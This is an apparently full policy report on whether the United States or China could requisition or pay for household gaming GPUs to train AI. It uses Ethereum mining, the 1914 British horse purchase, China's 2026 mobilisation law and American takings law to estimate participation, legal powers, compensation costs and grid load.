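Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people to run graphics cards (GPUs). Their computers competed to guess a number that would let them add the next group of transactions to the shared ledger, and the winner received newly created coins. This is called mining, and the number of guesses per second is the hash rate. McDonald (2021), in *Ethereum Emissions*, found that miners mainly used GPUs. Ethereum's designers had made the calculation depend on memory so that specialised machines would have little advantage.

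Nobody counted the cards, but the network's hash rate gives an estimate.

1. The asset manager CoinShares puts the peak at about 1,240 trillion guesses per second (terahashes, or TH/s) in mid-June 2022, in *Beyond Bitcoin*. The Block's *Ethereum Classic hits all-time high hash rate ahead of The Merge* (2022) has just over 930 TH/s for early September.
2. McDonald found that the median card drew 109 watts and that typical hardware made 0.48 million guesses per second for each watt by September 2022. Multiplying the two gives 52 million guesses per second (megahashes, or MH/s) per card. His sample of working miners in late 2021 was less efficient, at 0.38 per watt, which gives 41 MH/s.
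3. Some of the hash rate came from specialised machines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance includes them in its model of the network "to some extent" but gives no share. DSHR (2022), in *The Power of Ethereum's Merge*, mentions only "a few" of the newest model. The table assumes 10% to 30%, which also covers the GPUs that Nvidia sold only for mining.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
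| Hash rate (TH/s) | 930 | 1,100 | 1,240 |
| Share from specialised machines | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Typical card (MH/s) | 52 | 47 | 41 |
| Gaming cards mining (millions) | 12.5 | 19 | 27 |
| Share of 325 million separate GPUs | 4% | 6% | 8% |

The last two rows are this report's own calculations. Assuming a slower typical card would raise the count. *Green NFTs* (2022) uses an AMD card from 2018 that reaches 27 MH/s, and dividing the peak hash rate by that figure gives 45 million cards. But that card manages only 0.17 MH/s per watt, about half of what McDonald considers normal for recent hardware, so it is a poor choice of typical card for 2022.

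Spending offers a separate check. Bitpro, a company that bought and refurbished mining hardware, estimated that Ethereum miners had spent $15 billion on GPUs in 18 months, perhaps 10% of the supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze*. At $650 to $1,000 per card, $15 billion buys 15 to 23 million cards, which fits the table but fits the 10% estimate poorly. At the 2021 rate, about 72 million desktop cards shipped in 18 months, so the miners' share would be 21% to 32% (own calculations). That is closer to the estimate in *Close to the metal* that mining made up to 35% of consumer demand for GPUs. The $15 billion also leaves out gamers who mined on the cards they played on, as Cibean notes in *Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards*.

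Financial rewards therefore brought in nearly 70 times as many cards as Folding@home did. If those cards averaged 25 teraFLOP/s, which allows for many old AMD cards, their raw capacity was nearly 500,000 H100e, almost five times that of the largest AI data centre two years later (own calculations).

### Who the miners were

Most of those cards were not in gaming computers. McDonald analysed about 70,000 active computers a day in one mining pool, a group of miners who share their income. Machines slow enough to have a single card made up 31% of the computers but only 3% of the hash rate, while machines with about six cards or more supplied 74%. If the whole network looked like this pool, about 0.7 million of the cards were in single-card machines, or 0.2% of the world's separate GPUs. Counting every machine with fewer than about six cards raises this to about 6 million cards, or just under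 2% (own calculations).

A six-card machine may well have been in someone's garage, but its owner bought it to mine cryptocurrency. High pay mainly led people to buy cards and put them in racks, and it persuaded relatively few gamers to rent out the card they already had. A state that pays by the hour during a memory shortage might get the same response and bid up the price of new cards. Many of those cards would otherwise have gone to gamers, whose machines the state could also have used.

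### How participation followed profit

The Block's *Ethereum hash rate sets all-time high as price surges* (2021) links the rise in hash rate from 465 TH/s in July 2021 to 747 TH/s in November partly to the price of ether, Ethereum's currency. The comparison overstates the effect of price because July was unusually low. The network had been at 643 TH/s on 20 May, the day before China announced a crackdown on mining, and part of the later growth must have come from miners who had moved their machines abroad.

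Miners were slow to respond to falling profits. In early November 2021, when ether cost about $4,500, a 47 MH/s card earned roughly $3.80 a day and used 30 cents of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. By mid-June 2022, ether had fallen to about $1,200 and the same card earned about 60 cents a day. Its daily profit had dropped by around 90%, yet the network's hash rate was two-thirds higher than in November (own calculations, ignoring transaction fees). The Defiant reported at the time that even people in the industry were a little surprised that miners kept adding machines.

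This is probably because miners had already paid for their cards, and some were still waiting for deliveries. Once someone owns a card, running it makes sense whenever the income covers the cost of electricity. McDonald describes the same logic when prices rise. Owners first bring old, inefficient cards back into use, and people buy more only if the rise lasts.

Most GPU mining for Ethereum stopped for good once the payments ended, rather than moving to other coins. Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022 in a change known as the Merge (De Vries, 2022, *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability*). The next day, the large mining pool f2pool estimated in its *PoW Round Up* (2022) that other coins could support only 20% of the GPU hash rate in the long run. This was about right for the biggest alternative, Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot that used nearly the same calculation. Its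 hash rate rose from about 47 TH/s before the Merge to 236 TH/s (CoinShares) within weeks, so it took in about 15% of Ethereum's peak (own calculation).

A state could therefore keep owners in a scheme with modest payments, provided that the payments cover electricity, but attracting them at the start would cost more. Even with profits of $3.50 a day per card, growth took many months, which may be too slow for an emergency.

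### Why Bitcoin's machines are no help

Epoch AI also compares scattered training with Bitcoin, whose network is much larger. It estimates the network's cost at roughly $30 billion by multiplying the hash rate, about 943 exahashes per second, by a mining company's cost of $30 million per exahash per second. That sum would pay for an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could do a training run of 3e27 FLOP.

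The comparison shows how much money a network without a central owner can raise, but it doesn't measure existing computing power for training AI, because Bitcoin's machines can't train a model. *Modeling and Simulation of the Economics of Mining in the Bitcoin Market* reports that people mined Bitcoin on ordinary processors in 2009 and on graphics cards from 2010, and had chips built only for Bitcoin by 2013. These chips contain thousands of copies of one fixed circuit that scrambles a string of bits in a set way. They have no circuits for multiplying decimal numbers and can't run any other program. A state that seized a Bitcoin mine would get a building with a large power connection, which could be useful for housing AI chips, but it would have to supply the chips.

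### What an order to owners would require

To enforce an order, a state needs to know who owns suitable hardware. Neither the United States nor China is known to keep a register of graphics cards. Shops have records of some sales, but people resell cards, give them away and build them into computers for friends. Valve sees the hardware of Steam users who agree to its survey. Internet providers know where a connection is but usually not which card is behind it. China has an advantage because it already requires online players to register under their real names, though this identifies players and not their hardware. A state could instead order owners to register themselves, but owners who don't want their hardware used would have a reason not to.

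The state would then need software for every kind of device. A version for Windows and recent Nvidia cards would cover most of the useful capacity, and AMD cards would need a second one. Consoles run only programs that their makers have approved. Many owners, such as parents whose teenager set up the computer, would also need help.

Inspection is cheap for registered machines and expensive for all the others. A server can see whether a registered card returns work at a plausible speed. It can't see a card that nobody declared. If inspectors visited homes to look for those, and each managed 1,000 visits a year, checking 1% of the homes behind 55 million American cards would take 550 inspectors working for a year (own calculation). The problem is that such a low rate of inspection deters people only if the fine is enormous. An owner who cares only about money will obey if

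$$c < p \times F$$

where $c$ is the cost of obeying, $p$ the chance of getting caught and $F$ the fine. Suppose obeying costs $300 a year in electricity, wear and lost use. With a 1% chance of detection, the fine has to exceed $30,000, more than ten times the price of most cards. With a 50% chance, $600 is enough (own calculations). Courts and voters would probably accept the smaller fine and not the larger one, so a good register is worth more than harsh penalties.

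Some owners obey the law whatever the odds, and many would want to help in a real emergency. Others have several ways out:

- They can say that the card is broken or that they have sold it.
- They can put an old card in the computer and declare that one.
- They can register the card and then keep the computer switched off, blame the internet connection, or limit the card's speed.
- They can return false results, which the state can detect for some jobs and not for others.

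The state could not easily punish the third of these, because honest owners also have power cuts, bad connections and overheating cards. It would also have to exempt designers, engineers and people who work from home, who need their cards for a living, and households with metered internet or unsafe wiring. Other owners would then try to claim the same exemptions.

### Orders to the firms that control the software

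A state could instead give the order to the companies whose software the machines already run. Nvidia and AMD write the drivers, the programs through which a computer operates its graphics card. Microsoft, Apple and Sony control the operating systems or the consoles. An order to half a dozen firms could put the state's program on most civilian machines within weeks, without a register or any effort from the owners. Owners would also have to act to avoid taking part, and many people never change a default setting.

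Sony used this control over the PlayStation 3 to offer Folding@home to tens of millions of people, and in November 2012 it ended the service for all of them with an update. Such control is easiest with consoles, because an owner who refuses updates soon loses access to online games.

Control over graphics cards is weaker. In 2021, Nvidia began selling versions of its gaming cards that were limited to mining Ethereum more slowly, hoping to leave more cards for players. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Ethereum* records that miners found ways around the limit. They had a strong financial motive and shared their methods, so only a few of them needed the skill to break it. If a requisition were unpopular, people would probably develop similar workarounds. Owners could also keep an old driver, install a free operating system or disconnect the computer from the internet.

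Orders to firms would favour the United States, where most of these companies have their headquarters. China would have to distribute its program through drivers and operating systems that American companies maintain, and those companies could stop sending updates to China. China has more control over its own phone makers and game publishers. In either country, a channel for the government to run code on tens of millions of private computers would be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services. Software firms would resist for that reason even if the law were clear.

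The firms can install the software through an update and overcome some refusals, but an update can't make owners leave their computers on overnight. The state still depends on households for electricity, cooling and an internet connection.

### The horses of August 1914

Britain's purchase of horses at the start of the First World War is a good example of a requisition that worked. The army had about 25,000 horses in peacetime and needed well over 100,000 more to mobilise. In the years before the war, the police had counted the country's horses, and the army had classified them by the work they could do and chosen local buyers who knew the animals in their district.

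When war came, the buyers took between 115,000 and 165,000 horses in about twelve days, depending on the account. They paid roughly £40 for an ordinary cavalry horse and more for an officer's. Owners could dispute the price but could not refuse to sell. Buyers passed over animals that were too young, too old or too small. Lord Kitchener, the war minister, also exempted one pony after the children who owned it wrote to him.

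Britain had perhaps two to three million horses, so the army took 4% to 8% of them (own calculation). It stopped there because it had enough, so the percentage does not show how many owners would have complied. Nearly all the owners whom the buyers approached probably did comply, but the state never tested whether it could have taken half the country's horses in two weeks.

The case supports only the narrow conclusion that a state with a recent census and buyers already in place can quickly collect a small share of a widely owned good. Most of what made this easy does not apply to computers. A horse is hard to hide, the neighbours know about it, and an experienced buyer can judge it in minutes, whereas a graphics card can be hidden in a drawer. A census of graphics cards would also go out of date faster than one of horses, because about a fifth of cards go out of use each year if they last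 five years.

The more important difference is that the army needed nothing more from an owner once it had taken the horse, while a state that uses cards in people's homes needs the owner's cooperation every day. The 1914 purchase is therefore a better model for collecting desktop cards into halls, where the state would want perhaps a million of the fastest ones, than for running a program on the whole fleet. If laptops have 40% of the separate GPUs, Americans own about 33 million desktop cards, and a million is about 3% of them (own calculation), slightly below the share of horses that the army took.

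### Participation ranges

Multiplying the chances that an owner passes each stage gives an estimate of the share who would take part under compulsion. The values used here are assumptions for a country where the state orders owners to take part, software firms give some help, and there is no register at the start.

| Stage | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state identifies the owner or reaches the machine | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
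| The owner has no exemption | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The software works on the machine and its connection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| The owner obeys and keeps obeying | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Share taking part | 5% | 27% | 73% |

If the errors are independent, the likely range for participation narrows to about 10% to 50% (own calculation). The high end requires popular support as well as enforcement. It would be plausible in a country under attack, but much less so in a race to build a better AI model, which many owners might not see as an emergency.

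The next table sets this beside the other two arrangements, with the number of cards at the central value.

| Arrangement | Low | Central | High | American cards | Chinese cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 0.6 million | 0.7 million |
| Payment | 1% | 5% | 15% | 2.8 million | 3.3 million |
| Compulsion | 10% | 25% | 50% | 14 million | 16 million |

For volunteering, the low value is the share of owners who ran Folding@home at its peak. The high value is the bottom of Anderson's range and assumes that everyone hears the appeal. The central value of 1% is a guess that a national emergency would recruit ten times the share of owners that the pandemic did. Participation would probably stay at that level for a few months and then decline.

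The central estimate of participation when owners are paid is close to the 6% estimated for Ethereum. The actual share could be lower because most of the Ethereum cards were in machines built for mining, or higher because a state could make joining far simpler than mining was. The low estimate of 1% covers the case where those who respond are mainly people with one or two cards. The high estimate assumes generous pay and software that installs itself.

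These are shares of cards, and the shares of computing power may differ. Volunteers and miners tend to have faster cards than average, since hobbyists join science projects and mining on a slow card earns less than the electricity costs. Under compulsion, the participating cards would be slower than average, because the owners of the fastest cards have the most to lose and are the most capable of evading an order. A state could reduce that bias by also paying owners for accepted work, which would give them a reason to leave their machines on.

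## What the law lets a state take, and what it would have to pay

The last section's estimates for compulsory use assume that the state can lawfully order it. China has a law that probably allows it. The United States appears to have no general federal law of that kind in force, and its constitution would require the government to pay market value for whatever it took.

### China's mobilisation law

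China's legislature revised the National Defense Mobilization Law on 28 August 2026, and the new version took effect on 1 October. It defines mobilisation as measures that "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities", in the translation from China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to mobilise, according to the enacted text in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). The president then issues the order, and the State Council (the cabinet) and the Central Military Commission organise the work. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, these two bodies can take the necessary measures while reporting to the Standing Committee.

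聯合新聞網's *中國修訂國防動員法 經濟科技領域也納入動員範圍* reports that Article 63 of China's National Defence Mobilisation Law lets governments at county level and above take civilian resources once the country has mobilised and its reserves can't meet the need in time. The second condition would be easy to satisfy for computing hardware, since few governments keep a reserve of graphics cards.

Threats to China's "development interests", a term that 聯合新聞網 identifies as new, now also justify mobilisation. An official could argue that falling behind in AI threatens those interests even if no one has attacked the country, and the law does not require owners to agree.

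The revision also allowed the state to expropriate property (征收), whereas the 2010 version allowed only requisition (征用), according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*. In Chinese law, requisition is normally temporary, while expropriation transfers ownership. Running a program on people's computers overnight would be requisition. Collecting their cards into halls could be either, depending on whether the state meant to return the cards.

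### Whether a home computer is exempt

The 2010 version defined civilian resources as the facilities, equipment, premises and other goods that organisations and individuals own or use for production, services and daily life. A home computer fits that definition. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a briefing from a company that sells information about Chinese firms, gives a similar list for the new law: facilities, equipment, vehicles and premises. The briefing names only two exemptions, for personal necessities and for the assets of care institutions.

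The main legal question for Chinese households is therefore whether a computer is a necessity. The 2010 version exempted the goods and homes that individuals and families need to live. It did not list these goods, and an official in 2010 would have had little reason to consider graphics cards.

The case for exempting phones is strongest, because people in China use them to pay, travel and see a doctor. There is a reasonable case for exempting a family's only computer if a child studies on it or a parent works on it. The case is weak for a gaming card, since the computer can usually run on the graphics built into its main processor, and weaker still for a console. The exemption would therefore remove much of the roughly 2.2 million H100e of raw capacity in Chinese phones, but probably little of the 2.5 million H100e in gaming cards.

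An owner could also rely on the exemption for homes, because an order to keep a card running in a bedroom takes the household's electricity, internet connection and space as well as the card. This argument would probably fail, since the family could go on living there. County officials would make the first decision, and having a quota to meet would give them a reason to reject the argument.

### Surveys, payment and penalties

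China has no register of hardware, but the new law gives it a legal basis for one. Article 26 makes surveys of mobilisation potential part of the government's statistical system and requires those surveyed to answer truthfully, completely and on time. Once mobilisation begins, the offices in charge may also directly collect any information the normal surveys could not. Article 7 allows the state to collect and use data closely related to mobilisation. The government could use these powers to ask households about their graphics cards, or shops and game platforms for their records.

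None of the first 56 articles mentions computing power. The closest is Article 8, on developing mobilisation forces in emerging fields. It was added late, since the April draft reproduced in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026) has nothing like it among its opening provisions. In *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, 佟 (2026) interviewed two professors about the change for a military newspaper. Xu Kui of the National Defense University counted AI among the emerging fields. Li Weihai of the China University of Political Science and Law said that mobilisation now extends from people, goods and money to areas such as data support and the scheduling of computing power. Li's view is good evidence of how officials may read the law, but it doesn't bind them.

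Chinese law guarantees less compensation than American law. The Civil Code requires "fair and reasonable" compensation when the state expropriates or requisitions property. The 2010 mobilisation law was more specific, requiring the state to return what it had requisitioned and to pay for direct economic loss and for any property it lost or could not repair. Article 49 of the new law also sets direct economic loss as the standard for firms that do military work.

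If the same standard applies to households, an owner could claim for electricity and a worn-out fan. A claim for rent would be harder, because most owners weren't renting out their cards and so lost no income. They would probably get nothing for being unable to play games. The revised chapter still covers compensation. In September, a government spokeswoman reassured Taiwanese investors that the law sets conditions and procedures for any taking, according to 联合早报's *大陆修订国防动员法引台商资产疑问 国台办：会保障合法权益*. She didn't give compensation rates.

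OnlineKhabar reports that people who refuse an order or deliberately delay complying could face penalties and fines, but it doesn't give amounts. Under the 2010 version, a county government first set a citizen a deadline and then enforced the duty, while firms and institutions faced fines. Officials can easily enforce the duty for a truck by driving it away, but if a card has to run at home every night, they can enforce the duty directly only by removing the card.

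### Whether the national computing network reaches homes

China is also building a "national integrated computing network", which links data centres rather than every computer in the country. The planning commission and other agencies set out the plan in December 2023, building on an earlier programme to move computing work from the crowded east to the west, where electricity is cheaper. That programme has eight hub regions and ten clusters of data centres, including clusters at Horinger, at Wuhu and around Zhangjiakou, the city that administers Zhangbei. The network therefore already covers the areas of three of the four largest known Chinese AI sites.

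The network is meant to let a customer in one place use spare capacity in another. To do this, its operators need common ways to describe, price and schedule computing power, and fast links between sites. A household computer has none of these. It sits behind a home router, has no operator under contract, and may be switched off at any time.

The scheduling software could still be useful in a requisition, because a central system that already divides jobs among data centres could in principle treat a large pool of home computers as one more site. Someone would first have to build that pool, and the planning commission would be a natural choice. It set up a department for mobilisation shortly before the new law took effect, and 联合早报's *修订版国防动员法生效前 中国发改委设国动司* lists the department's duties as coordinating the work, planning construction and supervising the results. But the commission could add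 far more capacity, much more easily, by taking over commercial data centres. Article 60 is already a step in that direction, since according to Datenna it obliges telecommunications and network security firms to take on defence tasks and to train for them in peacetime.

### American powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the law that American presidents usually rely on to direct industry in an emergency. Its main powers are in two parts, known as titles:

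- Title I allows the president to require companies to accept government orders and fill them before others, and to allocate materials, services and facilities.
- Title III allows the government to lend money, buy goods and promise future purchases, so that companies expand production.

Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. The 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, so any use of them at the end of 2026 depends on a later extension. Even when fully in force, the Act gives the president no practical way to take a household's graphics card. A priority order sets which customers a supplier must serve first. It could put the government ahead of other customers at Nvidia or at a company that rents out data centres, but a household with a gaming computer isn't a supplier.

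A president might try to stretch the power to allocate "services" and "facilities" to cover home computers. The text refers to persons in general, and a lawyer could argue that an idle graphics card is a facility. A court would probably be sceptical, because Congress originally gave the president a separate power to requisition property, in Title II, and let it lapse in 1953. The Act's ban on hoarding scarce materials doesn't cover someone with one card in one computer, because it concerns people who store more than they reasonably need.

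Narrower laws still cover ships, factories that refuse military orders, and communications. Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closest to covering home computers. It allows the president to take control of wire communication facilities and their equipment during a war or the threat of one, in return for just compensation. Congress wrote it with telephone and telegraph companies in mind. Some lawyers have worried that it could extend to the internet, but using it to run calculations on private computers would require an even broader reading.

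State governors have broader powers to commandeer property than the president. California's governor, for example, may take private property in an emergency if the state pays reasonable value for it. These laws are meant for fires, floods and attacks within one state. Fifty governors would have to cooperate to assemble a national fleet of computers, and each would have to show that training an AI model was necessary to deal with a local emergency.

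The president can't take civilian hardware without a statute. The Supreme Court established this in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Congress would have to pass a new law, as it did in October 1941, when it allowed the president to requisition military equipment and the materials and machines for making it. That law let an owner who disputed the price take half of the government's offer at once and sue for the rest. A similar rule could make it easier to pay millions of households, most of which would not sue over a hundred dollars.

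### Just compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts normally understand this to mean market value, and they measure what the owner loses, not what the government gains. A government that requisitioned computing power would therefore normally have to pay for every hour it took a card from its owner, even though slow connections, drop-outs and the inefficiency of running many replicas might waste over nine-tenths of the card's work.

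*Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) shows how to value temporary use. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, in 1942 and washed soldiers' clothes there until 1946. The owner had no other plant, so it had to suspend its business. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the plant's market rent. It also owed some compensation for the customers the company lost, because the Army had in effect taken over the business as well as the building.

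An owner's special need for a thing, or personal attachment to it, has no market price, and the Court treated its loss as part of the burden of citizenship, for which the state owes nothing. Gamers could therefore claim rent for their computers but no compensation for their disappointment. An architect who works on the same kind of computer might have a better case, though lost business income is usually hard to recover unless the government takes the business itself.

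*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) confirmed that the rule covers movable goods. Under a programme from the 1930s, raisin growers had to hand over part of their crop to a government committee, 47% of it in one year, sometimes for no payment. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them about $480,000, the value of the raisins, plus a further penalty. The Court found that the government must pay when it takes personal property, just as it must for land, and that the family did not owe the fine. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the duty to pay applies to a person's car as it does to their home, and in principle it applies to a graphics card too.

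Running a program on a card in someone's home is less clearly a taking, because the owner keeps the card. The most helpful precedent is *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year, and the US Supreme Court held that this was a taking that required payment. A program that occupies a card for twelve hours a night seems at least as intrusive.

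Another rule from 1949 would reduce the payment. In *United States v. Cors*, the Court held that the owner of a tugboat requisitioned in wartime could not collect the part of its price that the government's own urgent demand had added. If a national AI emergency tripled the rent of graphics cards, the government could argue that it owed only the earlier rent.

### What an hour of home computing costs

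Online marketplaces already rent out graphics cards by the hour, so a court would have a market price to start from. The rents used here are assumed round figures, roughly what these marketplaces charge: 10 cents an hour for an RTX 5070 (plausible range 7 to 15 cents), 45 cents for an RTX 5090 (30 to 70 cents) and $2.50 for an H100 ($2 to $3.50). Actual rents change within weeks and differ widely between sellers.

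The payment for one hour of usable capacity is

$$P = \frac{v + w + c}{F \times D}$$

where $v$ is the value of the card's use after costs, $w$ is electricity, $c$ is wear, $F$ is the card's speed in H100e and $D$ is the product of the discounts. A marketplace rent already includes all three terms in the numerator, because the person who rents out the card pays for the electricity and eventually for a new card. Adding electricity and wear to the full rent would count them twice.

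If the state pays for hours worked, $D$ covers only the work that it pays for and then loses. It leaves out the discounts for hours when a card is off, owners who never join, and cards with too little memory, because the state doesn't pay for any of these. The central values from earlier are 0.85 for drop-outs and 0.6 for relative utilisation, which multiply to 0.51 for rollouts. Pretraining with 10,000 replicas adds a further factor of 0.17, which lowers $D$ to 0.087.

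The table assumes that American electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour and that the computer, excluding the graphics card, draws 100 watts. It spreads the price of the card, $600 for the RTX 5070 and $3,000 for the RTX 5090, over 30,000 hours of use. The figures below the first row are this report's own calculations.

| Per hour | RTX 5070 | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace rent (assumed) | $0.10 | $0.45 | $2.50 |
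| Electricity, included in the rent | $0.063 | $0.122 | not separated |
| Wear, included in the rent | $0.020 | $0.100 | not separated |
| Left for the use of the card | $0.017 | $0.228 | not separated |
| Rent per H100e of raw capacity | $1.62 | $2.15 | $2.53 |
| Rent per H100e of usable capacity, rollouts | $3.18 | $4.21 | $2.53 |
| Rent per H100e of usable capacity, pretraining | $18.70 | $24.80 | $2.53 |

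Both gaming cards are cheaper than an H100 per unit of peak speed, but more expensive once the discounts apply. For rollouts they cost 26% and 67% more, which is within the uncertainty of the rents, so a state with good software might well break even. For pretraining they cost seven to ten times as much as an H100. Even with the high value for every discount, an RTX 5070 would cost about $5.10 per usable H100e-hour in pretraining, twice the price of an H100.

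In the experiment by Song and colleagues, 76 RTX 5090s did the work of ten H100s, so an RTX 5090 was cheaper only if it rented for less than 13% of the H100's price. Readers can use this threshold to check the figure for rollouts against any day's prices. At $2.50 for the H100, the threshold is 33 cents (own calculation), near the bottom of the assumed range.

A court would have reasons to award less than the marketplace rent. Customers pay more for machines with fast connections and a record of staying online, which most home computers don't have. The market is also small, and rents would fall steeply if millions of cards appeared on it at once. But a flat national payment could leave some owners worse off. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, which many Californians pay, an RTX 5070 and its computer use 10.5 cents of electricity an hour (own calculation), more than the entire rent. A state could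 avoid this by paying for electricity at the local tariff, plus a fixed sum for wear and use.

Running the same card in China, at an assumed household tariff of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs 4.8 cents an hour in electricity and wear, compared with 8.3 cents in the United States. If the Chinese state owed only these direct losses, it would pay about $1.50 per usable H100e-hour for rollouts and $9 for pretraining (own calculations). Some households would pay more than the assumed tariff, because running the card 12 hours a day adds about 126 kilowatt-hours a month and Chinese households pay a higher rate once they pass a monthly limit.

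### One hundred days

A card used 12 hours a day for 100 days would work 1,200 hours. The table shows what a state would owe and the cost of renting H100s to do the same amount of work (own calculations, using the central discounts).

| Cards | Market rent | Electricity and wear only, US | Electricity and wear only, China | Same rollouts on rented H100s | Same pretraining on rented H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
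| 1 million RTX 5070s | $120 million | $100 million | $58 million | $95 million | $16 million |
| 10 million RTX 5070s | $1.2 billion | $1.0 billion | $580 million | $950 million | $160 million |
| 1 million RTX 5090s | $540 million | $266 million | $185 million | $324 million | $55 million |

The RTX 5090 row shows what faster cards would cost, but the United States may not have a million of them. In the December 2025 Steam survey, 0.6% of machines had an RTX 5090. If 85% of machines have a separate GPU, that is 0.71% of the 55 million American cards, or about 390,000 (own calculation). A fleet of ten million cards would need most of the 14 million American cards expected to take part under compulsion. Many of those 14 million are slower than an RTX 5070, so a real fleet of that size would cost less than the table shows and do less work.

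These are modest sums for a government in an emergency. The owner of an RTX 5070 would receive $120, and the owner of an RTX 5090 would receive $540. With payments this small, administration could be a large part of the total cost. If it costs $30 to register a household, answer its questions and pay it, ten million households would add $300 million, equal to a quarter of the rent.

Wear is the least certain cost. The table includes $24 per RTX 5070 for it, or 4% of the card's price, which would pay for replacing one card in 25. Cards in cramped, dusty computers may fail more often than this when they run at full load for months, and replacements would cost more during a memory shortage. If the cards failed at three times the assumed rate, the bill for ten million cards would rise by about $480 million (own calculation).

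The payments also assume that owners control their computers when no work is running. If the state reserved every card for all 24 hours, *Kimball Laundry* suggests that it would owe rent for the idle hours too, since the laundry's owner could claim rent for the whole period, even when the machines were idle. An idle card uses little electricity, so most of the extra cost would be rent, and it would add much more to the payment for an RTX 5090 than for an RTX 5070.

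### The load on the grid

A computer with an RTX 5070 draws about 350 watts at full speed, and one with an RTX 5090 about 675. A million of the RTX 5070 machines would draw 350 megawatts, and ten million would draw 3.5 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. Over 100 days, the ten million would use 4.2 terawatt-hours (own calculations).

National grids could power ten million cards. American demand peaked at about 760 gigawatts in July 2025, and Chinese demand passed 1,500 gigawatts the same month, so they would add less than 0.5% to demand in the United States and less than 0.3% in China. If all 55 million American gaming cards ran at once, at an average of 300 watts per computer, they would add 16.5 gigawatts, or about 2% of the American peak (own calculations).

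Homes also already have a power connection, whereas a large data centre needs a new power line and often its own gas turbines, which can take years. An extra 126 kilowatt-hours a month would raise an average American household's electricity use by about 14%. Most of the computing would run late at night, when demand is low and power stations have spare capacity. On streets with many gaming computers, the extra load would be noticeable mainly in summer, when air conditioning has to remove the computers' heat and adds perhaps a third to the electricity they use.

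The danger to the grid is that a central program could start or stop ten million computers within the same second. Ordinary demand changes smoothly because people switch things on at different times, but here it would suddenly rise or fall by 3.5 gigawatts, about as much as the worst single failure for which grid operators prepare. The software would have to spread each start and stop over many minutes. It should also pause when the grid is short of power, which would make the fleet a useful reserve.

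Home computers with an RTX 5070 provide 176 H100e of raw capacity per megawatt, about 15% of Colossus 2's figure (own calculations). A country with plenty of AI chips but too little power would therefore get less computing from its electricity if it moved work into people's homes.

### Low payment, high payment

If a state pays less than the full cost of a requisition, the total cost stays the same and the owners bear the rest. If the American government paid nothing, the owner of an RTX 5070 would spend about $76 on electricity over the 100 days and lose $24 in wear. For ten million owners that is $1 billion, not counting any value they place on using their own computers. This would act like a tax on people who own a gaming card, and it would be heaviest where electricity is expensive.

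Low payment also makes the order harder to enforce. In the earlier example, obeying cost an owner $300 a year, and with a 1% chance of detection the fine had to exceed $30,000. If the state pays $250 for accepted work, the owner loses only $50 by obeying, and the fine only has to exceed $5,000 (own calculation). Once the payment exceeds the cost, an owner who cares only about money will take part without any fine.

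A state may not need compulsion at all. In the United States, the government owes market rent for a card that it takes by force, so compulsion would save only the difference between that rent and the price at which enough owners would volunteer. In China it could save more, if the state pays only for direct losses.

The Ethereum boom gives a rough idea of the higher price. At its peak, miners earned a profit of about $3.50 a day per card, and perhaps 6% of the world's discrete GPUs took part. To offer the owners of a million RTX 5070s the same profit, a state would have to pay $4.50 a day per card, including a dollar for electricity and wear. That comes to $450 million for 100 days (own calculation), nearly four times the market rent. A million cards is about 2% of the American total, within the 1% to 15% range estimated for paid participation. Ten million is 18%, above that range, so payment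 alone might not be enough to raise that many.

A single national rate would overpay everyone who would have joined for less. The state could ask owners to name their price and accept the lowest offers first. Students in dormitories with free electricity might ask for very little. If the government later needed to compel other owners, the offers would also be evidence of market value. That could prevent many disputes over just compensation.

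At the Ethereum rate, however, a state should consider buying hardware instead. $450 million would buy 15,000 H100s at $30,000 each, excluding the servers, building and power. Over the 100 days, the million home cards would average about 16,000 H100e of usable capacity for rollouts, but only 2,700 for pretraining (own calculations). The H100s would do at least as much useful work in nearly every case, and the state would still own them afterwards. High payments to households make sense only when the chips are not for sale or would arrive too late.

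## Putting the estimate together and comparing it with the clusters

The full estimate covers only gaming cards and laptop GPUs, the most useful part of the civilian fleet, and assumes their owners receive a compulsory order. The table applies the discounts from the earlier sections in turn, with the low, central and high values in brackets. Figures are in H100e except in the last two rows (own calculations).

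| Capacity left after each step | US low | US central | US high | China low | China central | China high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw capacity | 1,200,000 | 2,100,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,300,000 | 2,500,000 | 4,300,000 |
| Participation (10%, 25%, 50%) | 120,000 | 525,000 | 1,500,000 | 130,000 | 625,000 | 2,150,000 |
| Enough memory (40%, 70%, 95%) | 48,000 | 368,000 | 1,425,000 | 52,000 | 438,000 | 2,043,000 |
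| Hours (30%, 50%, 80%) | 14,400 | 184,000 | 1,140,000 | 15,600 | 219,000 | 1,634,000 |
| Drop-outs (50%, 85%, 95%) | 7,200 | 156,000 | 1,083,000 | 7,800 | 186,000 | 1,552,000 |
| Relative utilisation (30%, 60%, 90%) = **usable for rollouts** | 2,200 | 94,000 | 975,000 | 2,300 | 112,000 | 1,397,000 |
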